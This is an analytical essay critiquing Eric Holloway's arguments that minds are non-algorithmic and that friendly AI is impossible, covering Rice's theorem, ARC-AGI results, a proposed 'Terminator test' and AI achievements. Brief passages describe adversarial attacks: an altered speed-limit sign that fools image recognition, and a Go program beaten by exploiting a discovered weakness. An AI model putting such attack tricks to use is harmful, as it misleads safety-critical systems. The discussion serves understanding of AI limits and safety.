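Holloway writes that his result holds "regardless of dataset or algorithm used". This is wrong for algorithms that use random numbers.

He could fairly reply that coin tosses add only noise. A related theorem supports this: neither processing data nor adding independent random numbers can increase the information the data contain about some outside fact. But an AI system that runs experiments or receives corrections from users collects new data, so $D$ changes.

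The reply also shows that entropy is the wrong measure, because it does not distinguish noise from knowledge. The order of 1,000 randomly arranged phone book entries has about 8,500 bits of entropy. Sorting the entries alphabetically removes all of that entropy and makes the book far more useful. A proof adds no entropy to the axioms it follows from, yet mathematicians may spend centuries looking for it.

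Holloway uses the inequality to dismiss the singularity, the idea that AI will replace human creativity, as a "mathematically refuted religion". But an AI system could outdo people at invention without raising the entropy of its data. The inequality would also apply to people if their ideas were a fixed function of their experience. To exempt people, Holloway has to assume that their ideas are not such a function, which is close to what he is trying to prove.

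### ARC-AGI and Bell's inequality

In September 2024 Holloway thought he had found a practical test. The AI researcher François Chollet had devised ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles made of colored grids. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after some change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Holloway reported in Mind Matters that people solved about 85% of the puzzles and the best program only 30%, despite a $1 million prize.

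He argued that each puzzle requires the solver to derive a new principle, so we can model the solver as a halting oracle. If people consistently solve such puzzles, he argued, that "strongly suggests the human mind is non-algorithmic". But he did not explain why deriving a principle should require an oracle. A puzzle's rule is usually a short procedure for changing one small grid into another. A program can generate candidate rules, test each on the examples and abandon any that take too long.

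Holloway compared this reasoning to Bell's inequality. In 1964 the physicist John Bell derived a limit on how strongly measurements of separated particles can agree if local realism is true. Local realism is roughly the idea that particles have definite properties and cannot influence each other instantly at a distance. A common version of the test combines four correlations into a number $S$. Local realism requires $|S| \le 2$, while quantum mechanics allows values up to $2\sqrt{2}$, or about 2.83. Experiments have found values above 2, so local realism is false. Holloway wanted a similar limit for minds, one that no algorithm can exceed but people do.

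ARC-AGI has no such limit, because for any finite set of puzzles there is a program that solves them all by looking up the answers in a table. Nobody would call this program intelligent, and writing it requires knowing the answers, but it is an algorithm with a perfect score. Holloway had relied on the existence of such programs in 2019, when he accepted that some program must reproduce everything a person does. No score on a finite test can therefore show that the solver is not an algorithm, and a gap between people and programs shows only that nobody has yet written a good enough program.

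That gap was probably smaller than Holloway thought. The *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the contest, lists a June 2024 score of 43% for Ryan Greenblatt's system, although Holloway may have had a different test set in mind. Greenblatt's system used a language model to write and refine thousands of candidate programs for each puzzle, which is a version of the Facegramizon search without an oracle. In December 2024, three months after Holloway's article, OpenAI's o3 model scored 87.5% in an expensive run, slightly above the figure he gave for people.

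The foundation has since released two harder versions. ARC-AGI-2 still uses grid puzzles, while ARC-AGI-3 consists of interactive games without instructions, in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal.

| Version | System | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | Greenblatt's program search | June 2024 | 43.0% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | OpenAI o3 | December 2024 | 87.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | NVARC, 2025 contest winner | November 2025 | 24.0% |
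| ARC-AGI-2 | Yi-Chia Chen, 2026 contest winner | December 2026 | 91.25% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra, standard setup | September 2026 | 62.7% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's setup | September 2026 | 99.9% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's setup | November 2026 | 100% |

The 2025 contest result comes from the foundation's technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). The GPT-6 scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The December results and the perfect score come from Faisal's news report (2026) in *ARC Prize 2026*.

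The two GPT-6 Astra scores differ because of the harness, the software that connects the model to the games. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves, while OpenAI's harness preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests. Constantin (2026) discounts the higher score for this reason in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. This is a reasonable point about the model's own capability, but it does not support Holloway's argument, because a harness is also a program.

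GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize also reports that the model described the workings of unfamiliar games as logical rules and developed its own shorthand for planning. This looks very much like deriving new principles, which Holloway took as a sign of a halting oracle. GPT-6 Astra is a computer program, so it cannot be one, and success on these puzzles cannot be evidence of one. Holloway had allowed for this possibility in 2024, writing that it "remains to be seen how well these results continue to hold up".

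## What has he written about AI risk and AI's achievements?

Holloway argues in two short articles for Mind Matters that nobody can guarantee that a powerful AI will be friendly. In the later one, *Move Over Turing and Lovelace* (Mind Matters, 2021), he calls for a "Terminator test" that would tell such a machine from a person. Mind Matters files this article under Holloway's name, as it does staff pieces that only quote him, but its use of the first person and its agreement with his signed 2019 article suggest that he wrote it.

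### Rice's theorem and the Terminator test

The title refers to two older tests of machine intelligence. A machine passes the Turing test if people talking to it cannot tell it from a human, and it passes the Lovelace test if it creates something its designers cannot explain. Holloway thinks neither test would protect people from a hostile machine.

His argument starts from Rice's theorem, which the American mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem extends Turing's result about halting to nearly everything a program might do. A property of programs is "semantic" if it depends only on what a program does, not on how it is written, and "non-trivial" if some programs have it and others do not. Rice proved that, for any property that is both, no algorithm can determine for every program whether the program has it.

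To see why, suppose an algorithm could tell whether any given program will ever do harm. To find out whether some program P halts, a programmer could write a new program that runs P in isolation and then, if P stops, deletes a hospital's records. The new program is harmful if and only if P halts, so the harm checker would also solve the halting problem. No algorithm can do that, so the harm checker cannot exist.

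Holloway argues from Rice's theorem that "we cannot guarantee benevolent AIs", because benevolence is a non-trivial semantic property. But the theorem, like Turing's, only rules out a single method that judges every program correctly. Developers can still prove that a particular program is safe. In 2009 researchers in Australia published a computer-checked proof that seL4, an operating system core with thousands of lines of code, does what its specification requires. Developers could also refuse to run any program unless a checker finds a proof that it is safe. Rice's theorem allows such a checker, though it would reject many harmless programs.

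Holloway is still right that nobody can guarantee the benevolence of today's most capable AI models, but the obstacles are more practical. Nobody has defined benevolence precisely enough to prove that a model has it, and a model's behavior depends on billions of learned numbers that researchers only partly understand.

He therefore wants a test that separates machines from people. He thinks that passing a machine as human might be fatal for everyone, but says that flagging a person as a machine is "not such a big deal". If 10 of 1,000 subjects are machines, and the test catches all 10 but also flags 1% of people, it would flag about 10 of the 990 people, so about half of those flagged would be human. In a city of a million with 10 machines, the same test would flag about 10,000 people, a thousand for every machine.

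Whether Holloway is right to accept such errors depends on what happens to the people flagged. If everyone flagged takes a second, independent test that is just as accurate, it will probably clear all 10 people wrongly flagged in the smaller example. But if the guards shoot on the first result, they will shoot as many people as machines. False alarms cannot be ignored altogether, because a test that flagged everyone would never miss a machine but would be useless.

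Holloway expects machines to learn to imitate any outward sign. He says the robots in *Terminator* used living skin to fool guard dogs, but in the films the skin fools people and the dogs still detect the robots. He suggests basing the test on the limits of computation, using the halting problem and NP-complete problems. An proposed answer to an NP-complete problem, such as drawing up a timetable without clashes, is quick to check, but every known algorithm can take impractically long to find one. He says people routinely solve problems of both kinds, though computers also solve many individual cases.

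He also claims that there is "zero research" into Terminator tests. But websites had been using CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to keep out bots, for about two decades, and Mind Matters files an article about them under the same "Terminator test" label. Dan Rockmore and David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute had already used the name for a test of whether a machine replaces or surpasses human intelligence, regardless of how much it resembles a person.

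### The robot that does the opposite

Holloway's 2019 article, *"Friendly" Artificial Intelligence Would Kill Us* (Mind Matters), argues without using Rice's theorem that a friendly AI is "logically impossible" because it would need to be both completely predictable and able to make decisions. He imagines a godlike robot named Alf that can output either 0 or 1. Its makers analyze its circuits and tell it which it will choose. If Alf can make decisions, it can choose the other number and contradict the analysis, so Holloway concludes that no machine can be both.

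He illustrates this with a program a few lines long that returns 1 when given 0, and 0 when given 1. But anyone who reads the program can predict what it will do with either input. Its makers cannot give it a correct prediction of its output, because it would return the opposite, but they can write down a correct prediction without giving it to the program.

Guaranteeing good behavior does not require predicting every action. A chess program may surprise its programmer with every move and still never make an illegal one. Similarly, Alf's makers can be certain that it will never output a 2.

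In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy quotes a broader objection to claims like Holloway's. The objection is that calling friendly AI impossible is a claim about every possible mind, which a single counterexample would refute.

Holloway probably does not expect a machine like Alf. The 2021 article, with its "humanized mass murdering robots", is partly a joke. A note under the 2019 article, probably by an editor, refers worried readers to his argument that AI cannot think like a human because the mind is a halting oracle. His warnings make most sense as a conditional claim that if engineers could build a machine with human powers of judgment, they could not make it safe. The Terminator test also fits his wider project, because it would need a task that people can do and no algorithm can.

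Even if his view of the mind is correct, a machine could still do great harm with entirely algorithmic abilities, such as finding security flaws or aiming weapons. Holloway himself thinks AI can outperform people in air combat.

### Dogfights, poker and proteins

He discussed air combat in a two-part podcast in which he, Marks and Bartlett counted down ten AI successes of 2019 and 2020. Marks wanted results that people were already using or had a clear path to using. Mind Matters released the second half in January 2021 as *AI Smash Hits 2020 Part II*, and reissued the countdown that October as *The 2020 AI Smash Hits*. Marks introduced Holloway as a senior fellow, so his promotion came before 2021. He also said Holloway worked for the National Institutes of Health, the US government's medical research agency, a job that the author notes do not mention.

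The sixth item was a simulated dogfight, run by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, in which an AI beat a human fighter pilot. Holloway called pilots "pretty replaceable". An AI can withstand 20 times the force of gravity, while a pilot passes out at about nine, and the open sky is a simpler environment than a city or a jungle. He guessed that the winning AI relied on control methods known for decades, but Heron Systems, the company that built it, had used deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network improves through trial and error.

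Holloway also observed that the AI won through tight turns and close pursuit, while the pilot kept trying new moves. He thought a pilot might still win in a contest that left more room for strategy, and he expected the Air Force to give pilots robot wingmen to command. Mind Matters quotes him making a similar prediction that the developers of an Air Force project on thinking planes would find a "human-in-the-loop" unavoidable for any useful system.

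Pluribus, a poker program from Carnegie Mellon University and Facebook that beat five professionals at once over 10,000 hands, came second. Holloway suspected that such programs have blind spots that people could learn to exploit. He was right about game-playing AI in general. In 2023 the amateur Kellin Pelrine beat a leading Go program in 14 of 15 games by using a weakness that another program had found.

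He had made the same point about image recognition, which hackers can fool with small changes to a picture. In his example, someone altered the 3 on a 35-mile-an-hour speed limit sign so that an AI read it as 85. Holloway blamed the size of the models, which have far more adjustable numbers than training examples. Many different models therefore fit the data equally well, and nobody knows how the chosen one will behave on other data.

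The top success was AlphaFold, the program from Google's DeepMind that predicts a protein's shape from its chemical sequence. Holloway accepted that it did better than players of the protein-folding game Foldit, but doubted that it had completely solved the problem. He asked whether DeepMind had tested it on new sequences, and how anyone could then know the answers were right. The organizers of the contest that made AlphaFold famous had already dealt with this by using proteins whose shapes laboratories had worked out but not yet published.

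Holloway's advice to keep doing experiments was sound, because a model can assign high confidence to a wrong prediction about an unusual protein. The biologist Andrei Lupas had spent a decade on one protein whose shape AlphaFold found in half an hour. Holloway correctly pointed out that AlphaFold could do this only because researchers like Lupas had spent decades working out the shapes of other proteins.

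During the countdown, Holloway raised the common complaint that once a machine succeeds at something, AI skeptics say it never required intelligence. Marks called this "a fair criticism" but replied that computer science sets limits on what AI can do.

In a companion countdown of overhyped stories, two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the three discussed Sam Altman, who had left the investment firm Y Combinator to run OpenAI. Mind Matters credits Holloway with the view that Altman was "taking a crazy movement to its logical conclusion". The movement was the pursuit of computers as smart as people.

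Holloway based his doubts partly on the age of AI's techniques. *Researchers: It Would Be Impossible To Control Super AI* (Mind Matters, 2021) quotes him as saying that recent gains came mostly from more computing power and data, while the basic techniques had hardly changed since the 1970s. Computing power and data did matter a great deal, but the transformer, the design behind modern language models, dates from 2017. Even an old method can produce new abilities when developers use it on a much larger scale.

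### Looking for the people behind the machine

In much of his commentary, Holloway looks for the human work behind an AI's success. He calls the most direct kind "Soylent AI", after *Soylent Green*, a 1973 film about a food made of people. He uses the term in *Can Uplift, a "Hive Mind" Chatbot, Solve Your Business Problems?* (Mind Matters, 2021), a staff piece about a chatbot whose promoters described it as a step toward superintelligence. Holloway found it hard to tell what Uplift was, but noticed that people helped run it. They could steer it toward a good answer and perhaps edit the result. His suspicion is useful and easy to test by taking the people away and seeing whether the answers get worse.

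The charge does not apply to a system that works unattended, so for such systems Holloway asks what people contributed beforehand. *Can AI Design AI?* (Mind Matters, 2021), another staff piece, includes his reply to the news that Google was using AI to design chips for running AI. He accepted that the designs outperformed human ones, but wrote that if intelligence is any process that achieves its goal effectively, then his soup spoon and a juicy hamburger are intelligent too. He thought the real question was where all this intelligence comes from. The joke works against a loose definition of intelligence, but Google's program searched for better layouts, and a spoon does nothing similar.

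### Marvin the pig and machine mathematics

In May 2021 the mathematician Adam Zsolt Wagner reported that a neural network had disproved five conjectures about graphs, which are networks of points joined by lines. Holloway responded with a parable, which appears in the staff-written *Did an AI Disprove 5 Math Conjectures With No Human Help?* (Mind Matters, 2021). The narrator owns a pig, Marvin the Marvelous, that solves advanced mathematical problems. He writes possible answers on eight bins, fills the correct one with slop, and gives Marvin all the credit for choosing it every time.

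In Wagner's program, the slop was a score. One conjecture concerned any connected graph with $n \ge 3$ points:

$$\lambda_1 + \mu \ge \sqrt{n-1} + 1 .$$

Here $\mu$ is the largest number of lines that can be chosen with no two sharing a point, and $\lambda_1$ is the largest eigenvalue of the graph's adjacency matrix, which depends on how densely the points are connected. Wagner's program generated graphs, scored them by how small the left side was, and learned from the best ones. It found a 19-point graph whose total was below the supposed minimum of about 5.24.

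Wagner deserves much of the credit, because he chose the conjectures and wrote the scoring rules. But unlike Marvin's owner in the parable, who must know the answer before he can fill the right bin, Wagner did not know which graph would work, or whether any would. His rules could only measure how close each attempt came. Even with the reward, the program found nothing in dozens of other cases.

The staff writer added that disproving a conjecture takes only one counterexample, while a proof requires creativity, "which isn't what computers do". This view agrees with Holloway's 2018 remark that computers can never originate anything. AI has since produced proofs as well. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AI systems sometimes formulate a conjecture, prove it and check the proof with minimal human help. In August 2026 OpenAI announced ten mathematical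 advances by its Astra model, including solutions to three problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Noga Alon of Princeton, who has solved dozens of Erdős's problems, told Quanta that such models are "changing dramatically" how mathematicians do research.

Some recent results still resemble Wagner's. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* describes how a researcher used Anthropic's Fable model to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, the claim that certain functions built from polynomials can always be reversed. The mathematician Andrew Blumberg considered this a much smaller achievement than a proof would have been.

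Nobody could have filled the right bin for the Jacobian conjecture or the Erdős problems, because nobody knew the answers. But people posed the problems and wrote the mathematics on which the models trained, so Holloway could say of these models, as he did of AlphaFold, that they drew on decades of human research. Any human mathematician also draws on earlier research, so this does not show that the models contributed nothing of their own.

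Holloway's criteria for creativity are another way to judge such results. "Does ChatGPT Pass the Creativity Test?", an article that Mind Matters files under his name, requires a creative work to be new and to provide a new insight. Being new isn't enough, because a sequence of 100 coin tosses is almost certainly new and nobody would call it creative. In 2023 Holloway used entropy to argue that AI creates no information. Insight is a better standard, since 100 fair tosses have 100 bits of entropy but provide no insight.

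AI's best mathematical results appear to meet both conditions, novelty and insight. Quanta Magazine describes a solution that used a branch of mathematics nobody had successfully applied to the problem before. Within days, related techniques had solved other important problems. Holloway says that novelty and insight are not sufficient for creativity, so he could accept that the results have both and still deny that the AI was creative.

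Holloway does not appear to have commented publicly on these 2026 results in mathematics, which came after his latest known contributions. His signed article on ARC-AGI appeared in September 2024, and in May 2025 he and Marks joined host Pat Flynn for a podcast, *AI Language Models: Real Intelligence Or Creative Thievery?* (Mind Matters). Flynn introduced the topic as why language from AI is not truly creative and depends on "a little artistic thievery".
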